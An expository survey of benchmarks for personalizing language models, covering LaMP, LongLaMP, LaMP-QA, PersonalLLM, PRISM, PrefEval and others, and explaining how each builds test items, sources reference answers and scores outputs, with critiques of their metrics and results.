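# Benchmarks of language-model personalization and preference following

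## What personalization benchmarks test and how they are built

Personalization means fitting the output of a language model (a program, such as ChatGPT, that answers text with text) to a particular user. Developers mostly train these models to give answers that people in general like, so a model that ignores who is asking gives an answer that would be reasonable for almost anyone. Personalization benchmarks are fixed sets of test cases that measure whether a model can improve on that generic answer for a given person. Many of them focus on preference following, a narrower task in which the model must respect a preference the user has stated or shown.

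*Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot "I don't like jazz" and later asks for travel recommendations in New Orleans. Jazz venues are popular attractions there, so a generic answer will probably include some. A good answer for this user leaves them out and still offers plenty to do.

The model first has to work out the user's preference, which is easy in this case because the preference is explicit, meaning that the user states it. A preference is implicit if the user shows it through choices or remarks without stating it, for example by turning down both jazz bars on a list of evening plans the chatbot had offered. That evidence is weaker, since the bars might simply have been too expensive. Preferences can also depend on the situation or change over time. *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a researcher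 who wants a paper to stress classical methods when writing with one colleague and computational methods when writing with another. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who enjoys Socratic discussion until she becomes a chief executive, and from then on wants direct frameworks. She never announces the change, so a model that relies on her old statement will answer her badly.

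The model also has to find the preference. The remark about jazz may be hundreds of messages back, among unrelated conversations, and the question about New Orleans doesn't contain the word "jazz".

The model then has to act on the preferences it has found. A chatbot can acknowledge that the user dislikes jazz and recommend a jazz club in the next sentence. It can also avoid violating any preference by recommending nothing useful. Zhao and colleagues further require what they call proactiveness, meaning that the model has to apply the preference without a reminder, as when the user asks about New Orleans without mentioning music.

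Finally, an automatic assistant's model has to judge whether the preference applies at all. If the same user wanted help with a school essay on the musical history of New Orleans, an answer without jazz would be absurd. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a person who likes jokes and emojis in everyday chat and now needs a letter asking a court clerk for a filing extension. Jokes in that letter would be over-application, the use of a known preference where it does not belong. Yoon and colleagues observe that existing benchmarks mostly assume a model should apply every preference it has. A benchmark built on that assumption would not penalize a model for applying every preference in every context.

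### The parts of a test item

A typical test item consists of a user, some record of that user, a query and a reference answer, which is what the benchmark counts as correct for that user. In the jazz example, the record is the earlier conversation, the query is the question about New Orleans, and the reference answer is a condition met by any helpful reply that avoids jazz. In other benchmarks, the reference answer is a specific text or number.

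The record comes in two forms. A user history holds the stored conversations, texts or ratings of one person. A user profile is a description of the person, such as demographics, stated wishes or a summary of the history. In BenchPreS, for instance, each profile lists about 152 attributes, and only five of them are preferences; the rest are facts about the person's circumstances. Authors do not use the two words consistently. Salemi, Mysore and colleagues (2023), in *LaMP*, write "profile" for what is really a history, and their definition of an item is the most exact of the lot. An item contains an input *x*, a target output *y*, and a set

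*P*ᵤ = {(*x*₁, *y*₁), (*x*₂, *y*₂), …, (*x*ₘ, *y*ₘ)}

of the user's past inputs, each with the output that the user produced or approved. In one of their tasks *x* is a news article, *y* is the headline its author gave it, and *P*ᵤ is that author's earlier articles with their headlines. The model receives *x* and *P*ᵤ and has to produce *y*. Without *P*ᵤ the task would be ordinary headline writing.

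A good query is one where a generic answer would probably violate the user's preference. For a user who dislikes jazz, a question about New Orleans meets this condition. If the user asked about a city with little jazz, a model that had forgotten the preference would still pass. Zhao and colleagues wrote all the queries in their benchmark, PrefEval, on this principle. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), who introduce the benchmark RealPref in *Towards Natural Personalization*, also warn against preferences as predictable as a dislike of fast food, because a model can satisfy them from common sense.

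Some teams also test whether their questions require knowledge of the user. For PersonaMem, the benchmark introduced in *Know Me, Respond to Me*, Jiang, Hao and colleagues (2025) removed questions that a model answered correctly without seeing any of the user's history. Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models all got wrong without it. Filters like these keep the test focused on the user. But they also fill it with people whose preferences differ from what a model would guess, whereas ordinary users presumably agree with the generic default fairly often.

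Benchmark builders also vary the length of the history, which they measure in units such as turns, sessions and tokens. A turn is one user message and the model's reply. A session is a series of turns on one topic. Tokens are the words or pieces of words that models process, and an English word averages slightly more than one token. Context length is the number of tokens a model receives at once, including the history and the query, and every model has an upper limit.

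Conversation length is better compared across these benchmarks in tokens than in turns, because their turns differ so much in length. In PrefEval, ten turns come to about 3,000 tokens and 300 turns to about 103,000, or some 340 tokens per turn. The histories in HorizonBench average about 4,300 turns but only 163,000 tokens, or about 38 tokens per turn.

Retrieval handles long user histories by selecting the parts that seem relevant and giving the model only those. Salemi and colleagues used it because their histories often exceeded what models could take in. They also argued that long inputs would still be costly to process even as input limits rose.

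### Where the reference answer comes from

All of this assumes that the people who build the benchmark know what the user wants. They can look up the capital of France, but usually not the answer to a personal question. The survey *Personalized Generation In Large Model Era* (2025) attributes the difficulty to the fact that only the target user can accurately tell whether a text fits. *Automated Evaluation of Personalized Text Generation using Large Language Models* (2023) makes the same point about outside judges, noting that a text one person finds highly personal may look generic to another. Even a full transcript of a real user's conversations would not reveal the correct answer because, as Li and colleagues point out, the same history can be consistent with several different sequences of underlying preferences.

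Benchmark builders have found four ways around this, and each involves a sacrifice.

The oldest approach uses records of past behavior as reference answers. LaMP, for example, uses the citations that researchers chose, the star ratings that Amazon customers gave and the subject lines that people wrote for their emails. These are choices real people made without a test in mind. But a record contains only the subject line the person wrote, not the others that would have pleased them just as well. *Reasoning-Enhanced Self-Training for Long-Form Personalized Text Generation* (2025) acknowledges that only the person who wrote the input can fully assess the output, and that existing datasets give no access to that person.

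A second way is to compute preferences instead of collecting them from people. *PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2024) starts from ten reward models, which are trained to predict how much people will like an answer and express this as a score. Each simulated user is a different weighted mixture of the ten scores. This method can produce any number of users, with an exact score for every answer, including new ones. But no actual person holds these preferences, and Zollo and colleagues do not claim that the simulated users accurately represent real people.

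Builders can also ask people to rate replies to their own messages. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 participants from 75 countries, who talked with language models on subjects of their own choosing and rated the replies. Unlike in the other approaches, the target user is the judge. Collecting these ratings is slow and expensive, and they cover only the replies that participants saw, so a model released later has none. Zollo and colleagues call this kind of evaluation a gold standard but consider it impractical to repeat throughout the development of a method. All the PRISM participants speak English, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the sample skews toward White, Western and educated people.

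For most recent benchmarks, the builders decide what an imaginary user likes, usually with the help of a language model, and then write or generate material that reveals it. They therefore know the reference answer in advance. Kim and colleagues chose this method over collecting real conversations because it let them control how the preference is revealed and make sure that the dialogue contains enough evidence to infer it. They acknowledge that synthetic users may not behave like real ones or differ from one another as much. Li and colleagues tried to make their simulated users more realistic by surveying 160 people over 13 weeks and using the answers to set how often and how strongly life events change the simulated users' preferences.

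BenchPreS also needs human annotators to decide whether a preference suits a given context, such as whether emojis belong in a letter to a court clerk when the imaginary user likes them. Yoon and colleagues dropped the cases on which people from different cultures might disagree, which makes the reference answers more reliable but leaves those cases untested.

The benchmarks' scores measure different things because their sources differ. A model scores well on LaMP by reproducing what a person once did, on PersonalLLM by giving answers that a formula rates highly, and on PrefEval by following a preference that the benchmark's builders wrote. Only PRISM records whether the user liked the answer.

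### How benchmarks score the answers

Most benchmarks use one or more of these methods:

- Accuracy is the share of items that a model gets right. Where the answer is a number, such as a star rating, the average size of the error does the same job.
- Word overlap counts the words and word sequences that a model's text shares with a reference text. The usual measure is called ROUGE.
- In multiple choice, the model picks one of several ready-made replies, only one of which suits the user. Blind guessing gets a quarter of the items right with four options and a fifth with five.
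- An LLM judge is a language model used to grade another model's answers according to written instructions.
- A reward-model score is the number that a reward model, or a mixture of several, assigns to an answer.
- A human rating is a score from a person, ideally the user for whom the answer was meant.

Multiple-choice testing takes few resources and gives unambiguous grades, but real users do not supply four candidate replies with their questions. Guo and colleagues regard open-ended writing as the closest to natural use, but it needs a judge. An ordinary LLM judge is unsuitable because, as Fu, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) argue in *PREF*, standard grading instructions apply the same standard to every user. The judge therefore needs the user's preference along with the answer.

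The judge can also have a narrower task than giving an overall grade. In BenchPreS, it determines only whether each preference shows up in the finished letter, while annotators label whether it should. Combining the two gives the percentage of unsuitable preferences that the model applied and the percentage of suitable preferences that it applied.

The table lists the main benchmarks. Unlike the others, PRISM is a collection of ratings with no fixed task for a new model to perform.

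| Benchmark | Authors and year | Source of the reference answer | Task | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMP | Salemi and colleagues, 2023 | Past behavior: what the person wrote, cited, tagged or rated | Predict a citation, movie tag or star rating; write a headline, paper title, email subject or tweet | Accuracy, average error, word overlap |
| PersonalLLM | Zollo and colleagues, 2024 | Computed: a weighted mixture of ten reward models | Give the answer that a particular simulated user would score highly | Reward-model score |
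| PRISM | Kirk and colleagues, 2024 | Ratings by the participants themselves | None fixed; participants converse with models and rate the replies | Human rating, 1–100 |
| PrefEval | Zhao and colleagues, 2025 | Planted in a conversation, stated or implied | Answer a later query, or pick one of four options | LLM judge; multiple choice |
| PersonaMem | Jiang and colleagues, 2025 | Planted: the simulated user's profile at the time of the query | Pick one of four replies | Multiple choice |
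| CUPID | Kim and colleagues, 2025 | Planted: a preference that holds in one context and emerges through feedback | Name the preference behind a new request; write a reply that satisfies it | LLM judge, for both tasks |
| RealPref | Guo and colleagues, 2026 | Planted: preferences generated from a profile | Pick one of four replies; accept or reject one reply; write an answer | Accuracy; LLM judge, 1–5 |
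| HorizonBench | Li and colleagues, 2026 | Planted: the generator's own record of the current preference | Pick one of five replies | Multiple choice |
| BenchPreS | Yoon and colleagues, 2026 | Planted in a stored memory; human annotators decide where each preference belongs | Write a formal message to a third party | LLM judge, checked against the annotators' labels |

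## Tests built from people's past writing and ratings

LaMP (Language Model Personalization) is a test built from existing collections of research papers, reviews, news articles, emails and tweets. Salemi and colleagues released it in 2023 and published it at ACL, a leading conference on language processing, in 2024. In each of its seven tasks, the model predicts what a person did in one case from records of what they did in others.

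| Task | What the model receives | What it has to predict | Source of the records | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation identification | A researcher's paper and two candidate references | Which of the two the researcher cited | Citation Network Dataset | Accuracy |
| Movie tagging | Description of a movie | The user's tag for it, out of 15 | MovieLens; descriptions from The Movie Database | Accuracy, F1 |
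| Product rating | Text of a review | The reviewer's star rating, 1–5 | Amazon reviews | Average error |
| News headlines | A news article | The author's headline | HuffPost | ROUGE |
| Scholarly titles | Abstract of a paper | The author's title | Citation Network Dataset | ROUGE |
| Email subjects | Text of an email | The sender's subject line | Avocado Research Email Collection | ROUGE |
| Tweet paraphrasing | A reworded tweet | The original tweet | Sentiment140 | ROUGE |

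In the citation task, the wrong candidate is a paper that one of the researcher's co-authors cited but the researcher did not. Both candidates therefore tend to come from the same field, so a model cannot rely on the general topic alone.

Some of the people in LaMP are unusually prolific, because Salemi and colleagues included only researchers with at least 50 papers and Amazon customers with at least 100 reviews. The average history ranges from about 16 tweets to nearly 290 news articles, depending on the task. The scores are therefore a poor guide to how well a model would serve a new user with three stored messages.

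The benchmark splits its data in two ways. In the split by user, nobody in the test set appears in the training set, so the test measures how well a method works for new people. In the split by time, the same people appear in both sets, but the test uses their latest records and the history contains only earlier ones. The split by time is closer to a real assistant's situation, because in the split by user a person's history can include papers written after the one in the test, which no assistant would have.

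### Retrieving a user's own documents

For each test case, Salemi and colleagues retrieved only a few items from the user's history. Suppose a journalist has written an article about bus fares and the model has to supply her headline. The method has four steps:

1. Form a search query from the input. In LaMP the query is simply the input itself, here the text of the article.
2. Retrieve the *k* most relevant items from the user's history. A search program called a retriever compares the query with the journalist's earlier articles and returns, say, the top four.
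3. Add these items to the prompt, which is the text the language model will read. Each earlier article appears with its headline in front of it, and the new article comes last.
4. Generate the answer. The language model reads the prompt and writes a headline.

In symbols, the prompt is

*B*(*x*, *R*(*Q*(*x*), *P*ᵤ, *k*))

where *x* is the input, *Q* forms the query, *R* retrieves *k* items from the history *P*ᵤ, and *B* builds the prompt.

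Salemi and colleagues compared several retrievers. BM25 ranks items by the words they share with the query, while Contriever, a neural network, ranks them by similarity of meaning. A third takes the most recent items, and a fourth picks items at random.

The main experiments allowed 512 tokens of input and reserved 256 of them for the new article, which left 64 tokens for each of four retrieved items. The program cut whatever did not fit, starting with the body text to preserve the headline. Salemi and colleagues also tried fusion-in-decoder, in which the model processes up to 16 items separately and combines them while writing. This method has room for more history but only works with models trained for it.

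### Results on the original tasks

The first results are dated, because the models are from 2023 or earlier. Adding retrieved records improved scores by an average of 12.2% for models that had not been trained on the tasks. The average gain was 23.5% for FlanT5-base, a small model with 250 million parameters that was fine-tuned with extra training on each task.

The gains differed a lot between tasks. In the split by user, FlanT5-base's accuracy on citations rose from 51.8% to 75.4% (chance is 50%), but its ROUGE score on tweets rose only from 0.509 to 0.528. Both untuned models, FlanT5-XXL and GPT-3.5, did slightly worse on tweets with the history than without it.

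Adding items from a user's history can raise a model's score even if the model learns nothing about the user, because the items also serve as worked examples of the task. Salemi and colleagues included a control for this, a random item from anyone's history. On email subjects, FlanT5-base scored 0.379 with no example, 0.473 with a random email from anyone, and 0.486 with a random email from the sender. Most of the gain from 0.379 to 0.486 therefore had little to do with the sender. The score reached 0.586 only when BM25 picked the sender's most relevant email. Earlier messages from the same thread, which have nearly the same subject line, could explain this jump, but this is a guess.

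The gain from using a person's own history was larger on the citation task. Accuracy was 53.9% with one random item from anyone's history, 59.8% with a random paper by the same researcher, and 68.8% with the researcher's most relevant paper.

Raw scores on the movie tagging task can be misleading as a measure of personalization. A support vector machine, a much older kind of classifier, tagged about 61% of the test movies correctly without any user history, while FlanT5-base tagged 56% correctly with four retrieved items in its prompt.

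Later work mostly tried to choose the history better. *Optimization Methods for Personalizing Large Language Models through Retrieval Augmentation* (2024) trained the retriever and beat the previous best results on six of the seven tasks, with an average improvement of 5.5%. Wang, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Isolated Behaviors*, compress each history into a numerical summary and add a second summary shared by similar users. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Less Is Personal*, add records to the prompt one at a time and stop when the next one no longer seems worth its length.

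The next table compares the best scores from these two papers with those from 2023, all on the time-based split. The rating scores are average errors in stars, so lower is better.

| Task | Salemi and colleagues, no history | Salemi and colleagues, best | Wang and colleagues, no history | Wang and colleagues, best | Liu and colleagues, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations (accuracy) | 0.628 | 0.714 | 0.464 | 0.631 | 0.686 |
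| Movie tags (accuracy) | 0.506 | 0.661 | 0.366 | 0.531 | 0.539 |
| Ratings (error) | 0.280 | 0.250 | 0.498 | 0.260 | 0.269 |
| Headlines (ROUGE-1) | 0.159 | 0.177 | 0.145 | 0.193 | 0.199 |
| Scholarly titles (ROUGE-1) | 0.462 | 0.479 | 0.441 | 0.516 | 0.482 |
| Email subjects (ROUGE-1) | 0.479 | 0.547 | – | – | – |
| Tweets (ROUGE-1) | 0.462 | 0.516 | 0.448 | 0.535 | 0.530 |

Neither 2026 method beats the small 2023 model on citations, tags or ratings, though both beat it by modest margins on headlines, titles and tweets. The comparison is rough because Salemi and colleagues trained FlanT5-base on thousands of examples of each task, whereas the newer teams left their language models unchanged and trained only smaller components around them. Wang and colleagues also used the validation sets, since the organizers don't release the test sets, but the 2023 validation scores show the same pattern.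 The newer language models have 7 to 9 billion parameters, about thirty times as many as FlanT5-base, and the tasks are still not easy for them. The largest current models might do better. The difficulty probably comes more from how little a person's history reveals about any single headline or tag than from limits in language ability.

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, have made little difference here either. *Reasoning Meets Personalization* (2025) compared ordinary Qwen models with reasoning versions of the same size. With 7 billion parameters, the ordinary model identified up to 76.5% of citations and the reasoning version up to 72.3%. With 32 billion parameters, the reasoning version predicted product ratings with less error than the ordinary model.

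In the most informative control on these tasks, Liu and colleagues replaced a user's records with other people's, matched for topic, length and relevance to the input. They combined the scores on all six tasks into one index, with the score for the user's own records set to 100. The index was 99.1 with the matched records, and replacing the entire history lowered it only to 98.0.

Liu and colleagues also used a finer measure: how much the records raised the probability that the model assigned to the person's actual answer. Matched strangers' records produced a little under 60% of the gain from the user's own records, and a complete swap produced about an eighth. So the user's records do contain useful personal information, but the benchmark's usual metrics barely detect it.

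Liu and colleagues found that answer quality was highest with five history records per prompt and lower with ten. Some answers were worse than those produced with no history: 23.2% with five records and 31.7% with ten.

### What word overlap rewards

Four of the seven tasks depend on ROUGE. Its simplest version, ROUGE-1, counts the words that the model's text shares with the reference text and relates them to the length of both. Suppose the journalist's own headline was "City council votes to cut bus fares" and the model wrote "Council backs cheaper bus travel". The two share "council" and "bus". Two of the model's five words appear in the reference, and two of the reference's seven words appear in the output. The F1 score combines both rates:

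F1 = 2 × 2 / (5 + 7) = 0.33

ROUGE-L, which counts the longest series of shared words in the same order, also finds two words and gives the same 0.33.

Yet a reader might well prefer the model's headline because it is shorter and puts the benefit to passengers first. The journalist might have accepted it too if offered it. The headline "City council votes to raise bus fares" reports the opposite of what happened, but it shares six words with the reference and scores 2 × 6 / (7 + 7) = 0.86.

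LaMP's headlines are about ten words long, so a ROUGE-1 of 0.2 in the table means that the model's headline shares roughly two words with the journalist's. The rise in headline scores from 0.177 in 2023 to 0.199 in 2026 amounts to about a fifth of a word per headline.

Salemi and colleagues acknowledged from the start that metrics such as ROUGE don't take the user into account and may not suit personalized writing. Other researchers have since compared ROUGE with LLM judges and with models trained to recognize an author's style.

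### Problems with the data

The email subject task uses the Avocado Research Email Collection, which is available only under a restrictive agreement. Salemi and colleagues chose it for that reason, since language models may have seen the public web data in the other tasks during training. A model that has memorized a headline does not have to infer it from the author's habits, and Salemi and colleagues warn that models may do worse on unseen material than their LaMP scores suggest. But the restriction also keeps most researchers from using the one task designed to rule out this prior exposure. Wang and colleagues omitted it because the data are not public, and Liu and colleagues report the same six tasks. The email task also showed one of the largest gains in 2023, so an average over all seven tasks is not comparable with a later average over six.

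The tweet task has a different flaw. Nobody had collected pairs of plain and personal versions of the same tweet, so Salemi and colleagues had GPT-3.5 paraphrase real tweets, then used the paraphrases as inputs and the originals as reference answers. A model therefore has to undo GPT-3.5's rewording, which nobody asks an assistant to do. The paraphrases keep many of the original words, which presumably explains why models score about 0.45 to 0.5 without any user history. Retrieved tweets can even lower the score, as in tests by Wang and colleagues, where adding the user's most recent tweets reduced it from 0.448 to 0.418.

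Salemi and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers choose from far more than two papers when they cite, and that reviews on shopping sites normally come with a star rating, so there is little need to predict one from the text.

### Longer texts

LaMP asks for a headline or a subject line, but people more often want help with the whole text. Kumar, Viswanathan and colleagues (2024), in *LongLaMP*, kept the design and lengthened the output. Their benchmark has four tasks:

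- Complete an email from its subject and opening, with the sender's earlier emails as history (Avocado again).
- Write the abstract of a paper from its title and some keywords, with the author's earlier papers as history.
- Write an Amazon review from the product description, the customer's rating and a summary of the customer's experience.
- Write a Reddit post from a summary of it, with the user's earlier posts as history.

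The reference texts range in average length from about 90 tokens for emails to about 300 for reviews. Kumar and colleagues scored the results with ROUGE and METEOR, a related measure that also counts synonyms and different forms of the same word as matches.

Retrieval again helped some tasks much more than others. In the split by user, it raised GPT-3.5's ROUGE-1 score from 0.387 to 0.416 on abstracts, from 0.277 to 0.290 on Reddit posts and from 0.275 to 0.286 on reviews. On emails, it almost doubled the score of the open model LLaMA 2, from 0.177 to 0.349. Kumar and colleagues did not run GPT-3.5 on the emails because the emails are private. The average ROUGE-1 gain of about 30% that they report therefore depends heavily on the email task, which few others can repeat.

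Too much history also lowered scores in LongLaMP. When Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned FlanT5-base to write abstracts, retrieving four papers reduced its score from 0.367 to 0.320, while retrieving one or two made almost no difference.

Word overlap is an even weaker measure for a 300-word review than for a headline, because there are many more ways to write a good review. Kumar and colleagues concede that their metrics do not fully capture long or personalized writing, but keep them because they are widely known and allow systems to be compared. *Reasoning-Enhanced Self-Training for Long-Form Personalized Text Generation* uses the LongLaMP tasks but evaluates the output with a language model instead of ROUGE.

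### Imitating an author and serving a user

A good score on these benchmarks shows that a model can predict, to some extent, what a person would write or choose, but not that it can give that person the help they want.

People often ask for help with writing because they are unhappy with what they write. A manager who writes vague subject lines may want clearer ones, but LaMP would score a model higher for producing another vague one. The citation task has the same problem. A model that recommends the second candidate gets the item wrong even if that paper was more useful and the researcher had missed it.

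Salemi and colleagues note that their headline-generation task personalizes for authors rather than readers. A journalist's archive would not contain the preferences of someone who reads the news through an assistant. More generally, a person's writing contains little direct evidence about what they like to read, since someone who writes long, rambling emails may still want short answers.

Salemi and Zamani (2025) argue in *LaMP-QA* that writing on a user's behalf is mainly about mimicking the user's style and preferences, whereas answering a user's question means meeting that user's need for information. In their view, LaMP and LongLaMP cover only writing on a user's behalf.

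The main strength of these benchmarks is their large number of records from real people. LaMP's test sets contain between about 900 and 2,500 items per task. Apart from the paraphrased tweets, no language model helped produce the task material, so the people differ from one another as much as real people do. Researchers can also rerun the tests on every new model at little cost, which is impossible with live participants.

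For some products, imitation is what the user wants. An assistant that drafts emails for its user to sign, for example, should sound like the user. LongLaMP's email task is close to this use, and an email the person actually sent is decent evidence of what they would accept.

A large sample also makes ROUGE scores more reliable. A good headline may score badly by chance, but over 1,800 headlines these errors largely cancel out, and a method that picks up authors' habits should score higher on average. A larger sample doesn't fix a mismatch between a person's recorded behavior and the help they want. A test that rewards vague subject lines will still reward them with a million emails. The defence therefore holds for tools that write in the user's name, but not for assistants that answer the user's questions.

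### LaMP-QA: testing what the person wanted to know

LaMP-QA is meant to test how well a model answers real people's questions, rather than how well it imitates their writing. Salemi and Zamani built it from StackExchange, a group of websites where people post questions for others to answer. Each post has a title that states the question and a longer description of what the person needs. The model sees the title and the person's earlier posts but not the description, which is the basis for grading its answer.

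Suppose someone asks how to start running and explains in the question's description that she has a bad knee and can only train before work. Gemini 1.5 Pro extracts from the description the points that a good answer should address, which Salemi and Zamani call aspects. Here the aspects would be the knee and the early hours. An LLM judge then gives the answer 0, 1 or 2 points for each aspect, and the final score is the average, rescaled to a range of 0 to 1.

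Gemini also removed factual questions whose answer is the same for everyone, along with posts too vague to grade. This left 2,830 test questions on arts and entertainment, lifestyle and personal development, and society and culture. Each has about five aspects, and the histories average more than 100 earlier posts. Human annotators rated the quality of the aspects for 100 questions at 4.9 out of 5.

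| Model | No history | Random other person's history | Asker's history | Asker's history and planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) | 0.327 | 0.281 | 0.400 | 0.457 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) | 0.416 | 0.347 | 0.428 | 0.453 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.468 | 0.374 | 0.471 | 0.534 |

The planner in the last column is a second model that Salemi and Zamani trained to predict the aspects from the question and the retrieved posts. The answering model uses these predictions as a guide. The largest reported improvement over answers without a history is 39%, for Gemma 2 with the planner. GPT-4o mini, the strongest model in the test, barely improved with the history alone, and its score on lifestyle questions fell from 0.511 to 0.488.

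Part of the planner's benefit may come from learning what StackExchange users generally want to know. The user's history also contributes, since scores with the planner rose as Salemi and Zamani increased the number of retrieved posts from zero to ten.

Every model did worse with a random person's history than with no history. Salemi and Zamani take this as confirmation that the histories are specific to their users, but random posts are mostly about other subjects, so they may have lowered performance simply by distracting the model. A stricter test would use a stranger's posts on the same subject, like the matched records of Liu and colleagues.

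The grading improves on word overlap because an answer can use any wording that covers the aspects. For 100 pairs of answers, it picked the same winner as human annotators 73% of the time, compared with 58% for an LLM judge that gave a single overall score. However, the annotators were not the people who had asked the questions. The scores also depend heavily on the judge, with the average falling from 0.94 for the smallest judge to 0.44 for the largest. Because the method rewards coverage without penalizing extra material, it probably favors long answers.

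A more basic problem is that the history may not contain the answer. If the runner never mentioned her knee before, no model can know about it, and nobody has established how high a perfect model could score. In ordinary use, she would have told the assistant about her knee, just as she told StackExchange. LaMP-QA measures how well old posts can replace an explanation that the person was willing to give.

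Researchers still use LaMP-QA. *Pathways of Thoughts* (2025) describes it as the only public dataset for long personalized answers, and *Rubric-Aware On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Personalization* (2026) uses it in every experiment. *CoPA*, a newer benchmark with 1,985 user profiles by Su, Liu and colleagues, starts from cases in which a person's choice went against the community consensus. That choice is evidence that the generic default would probably be wrong for that person.

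## Simulated users whose preferences are computed

LaMP-QA is limited by what people mentioned in their old posts. PersonalLLM (Zollo et al., ICLR 2025) avoids this problem by computing each user's preferences with a formula.

The formula can also score new answers that collections of human ratings don't cover. Researchers often use automatic judges to score such answers, but *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) points out that these judges tend to favor majority taste.

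### A population built from ten reward models

The benchmark contains 10,402 open-ended prompts, of which 1,000 are for testing. Nearly four fifths of the prompts come from two datasets that Anthropic collected to train helpful assistants. Eight language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, answered every prompt.

Older preference datasets often pair a good answer with a bad one, so almost everyone picks the same one. Zollo and colleagues wanted eight good answers to each prompt that would appeal to different people. For example, when asked what to try in Italy, one model might suggest pizza in Naples and another shopping in Milan. Some prompts leave little room for taste, though. The prompt in the sample record in the paper's documentation is a request for five words that rhyme with "cat". All eight answers list words like "bat" and "hat", but a simulated user still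 has a favorite among them.

Ten publicly available reward models then scored every answer. A simulated user is a set of ten weights, one for each reward model, and the user's liking for answer *y* to prompt *x* is the weighted sum of the ten scores:

*R*ᵢ(*x*, *y*) = *w*₁ · *RM*₁(*x*, *y*) + *w*₂ · *RM*₂(*x*, *y*) + … + *w*₁₀ · *RM*₁₀(*x*, *y*)

Here *i* is the user, *w*₁ to *w*₁₀ are that user's weights, and *RM*₁ to *RM*₁₀ are the reward models. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. An example with two reward models and two answers shows how different weights produce different favorites:

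| | Answer A | Answer B | Favorite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from reward model 1 | 2 | 1 | A |
| Score from reward model 2 | 0 | 3 | B |
| User with weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.8 | 1.2 | A |
| User with weights 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.6 | 2.4 | B |
| User with weights 0.7 and 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 | B |

The last user gives most of the weight to reward model 1 but prefers B, which that model scores lower, because the gap between the two answers' scores is larger under reward model 2. In this example, a user prefers A only if reward model 1 has more than 0.75 of the weight. The formula does not put the reward models' scores on a common scale, so a model with widely spread scores can influence users' preferences more than its weight suggests.

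Zollo and colleagues draw the weights at random from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of generating sets of positive numbers that add up to 1. Its concentration parameter, α, controls how evenly each user's weight falls across the reward models. If α is very small, nearly all of a user's weight falls on one reward model, so there are effectively only ten types of user. If α is very large, every user gives each reward model about a tenth of the weight, so they all like the same answers.

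The main experiments use α = 0.05. Under the resulting distribution, about 91% of users put more than half of their weight on a single reward model, so most of the benchmark's users are variations on ten types.

### More variety than persona prompting

Persona prompting is a more common way to simulate users. The researcher gives a model a description of someone, perhaps their age, job and ethnicity, and asks which answer that person would prefer. Zollo and colleagues object that this invites stereotypes and produces users who are too much alike.

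To check the second point, they had 1,000 of their simulated users choose a favorite among the eight answers to each test prompt. The most popular answer won a majority on only about half of the prompts. When they used 1,000 personas instead, it won a majority on nearly 90%. On roughly 60% of prompts, at least five of the eight answers were the favorite of at least one simulated user, compared with about 30% for the personas.

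The comparison is somewhat lopsided because it sets disagreement among ten reward models against the effect of a short description on one of them. For the personas, Zollo and colleagues added a persona description to the input of a single reward model, one of the ten in their own population. A chatbot playing the same personas might have produced more or less variety.

Variety is also easy to produce. If 1,000 users picked among eight answers at random, no answer would come close to a majority, and the population would look more diverse than either of these. What matters is whether the users disagree about as much as people would, and over the same things. Zollo and colleagues collected no human votes on these answers, so the comparison shows only that one simulation is more varied than another. (Whether persona-prompted simulators match individual people is a separate question, which *PRISM-X*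 (2026) examines by giving simulators the profiles of real participants.)

The disagreements are partly systematic, however. Zollo and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each user's choices to see which features of an answer predicted them. Most users liked educational answers and disliked very formal ones, though to different degrees, and there was no population-wide preference for long answers or bullet points. Users also disagreed more on prompts with words like "imagine" or "poem" than on prompts that began with "who" or "when", as one would expect from people.

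### The comparison with opinion surveys

The only comparison with human answers uses OpinionQA, a set of survey questions that Santurkar and colleagues turned into a test for language models in 2023. One question asks how worried the respondent is about computer programs making hiring decisions, with four options from "very worried" to "not at all worried". Zollo and colleagues treated the options as answers, let their simulated users choose among them, and compared their choices with those of real Americans.

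The score is 1 − *W*, where *W*, the Wasserstein distance, measures roughly how many respondents would have to change their answer, and how far along the scale, for the two sets of results to match. A perfect match scores 1. The simulated population scored 0.839 for the United States as a whole, higher than any language model in the original study, and it also scored higher for 59 of 60 demographic groups.

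OpenAI's ada, a small early model, was only 0.01 to 0.02 behind for most groups. The far more capable text-davinci-003 scored around 0.70, so a high score evidently doesn't require much ability.

A bigger problem is that OpinionQA's score compares whole populations, one question at a time. Suppose 60% of Americans worry about hiring programs and 60% want stricter rules for them, and these are mostly the same people. A simulated population could match both percentages, and get a perfect score, even if most of its worried users opposed the rules. Hardly any of its users would then resemble a real respondent, which matters because personalization is about individuals. OpinionQA also covers political and social attitudes, which may have little to do with how someone likes a chatbot to explain a recipe.

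### Learning from one user's feedback

Zollo and colleagues used the benchmark to test in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt without retraining. They gave each of 1,000 new users one test prompt and found five similar prompts for which the user's most and least favorite answers were known. Llama 3 8B, a small open model, saw one, three or five of these examples and answered the test prompt. The researchers scored this answer with the user's formula.

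Examples of a user's favorite answers worked best. They beat pairs of favorite and least favorite answers, even though the pairs contain more information about the user. Every kind of example worked better than none, including least favorite answers falsely labeled as favorites.

Zollo and colleagues suggest that the last result arose because all eight models that wrote the example answers are stronger than Llama 3 8B, so even an answer the user disliked is good writing to imitate. Examples from strangers helped on LaMP too. To separate personal fit from general quality, the experiment would need one more condition that uses another user's favorite answers as examples.

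The best evidence of personalization is that the chatbot did better when the prompt correctly labeled a user's least favorite answers as disliked than when it labeled the same answers as favorites. But the users share some tastes, such as a dislike of very formal answers, so part of what the chatbot learned from the correct labels may apply to all users.

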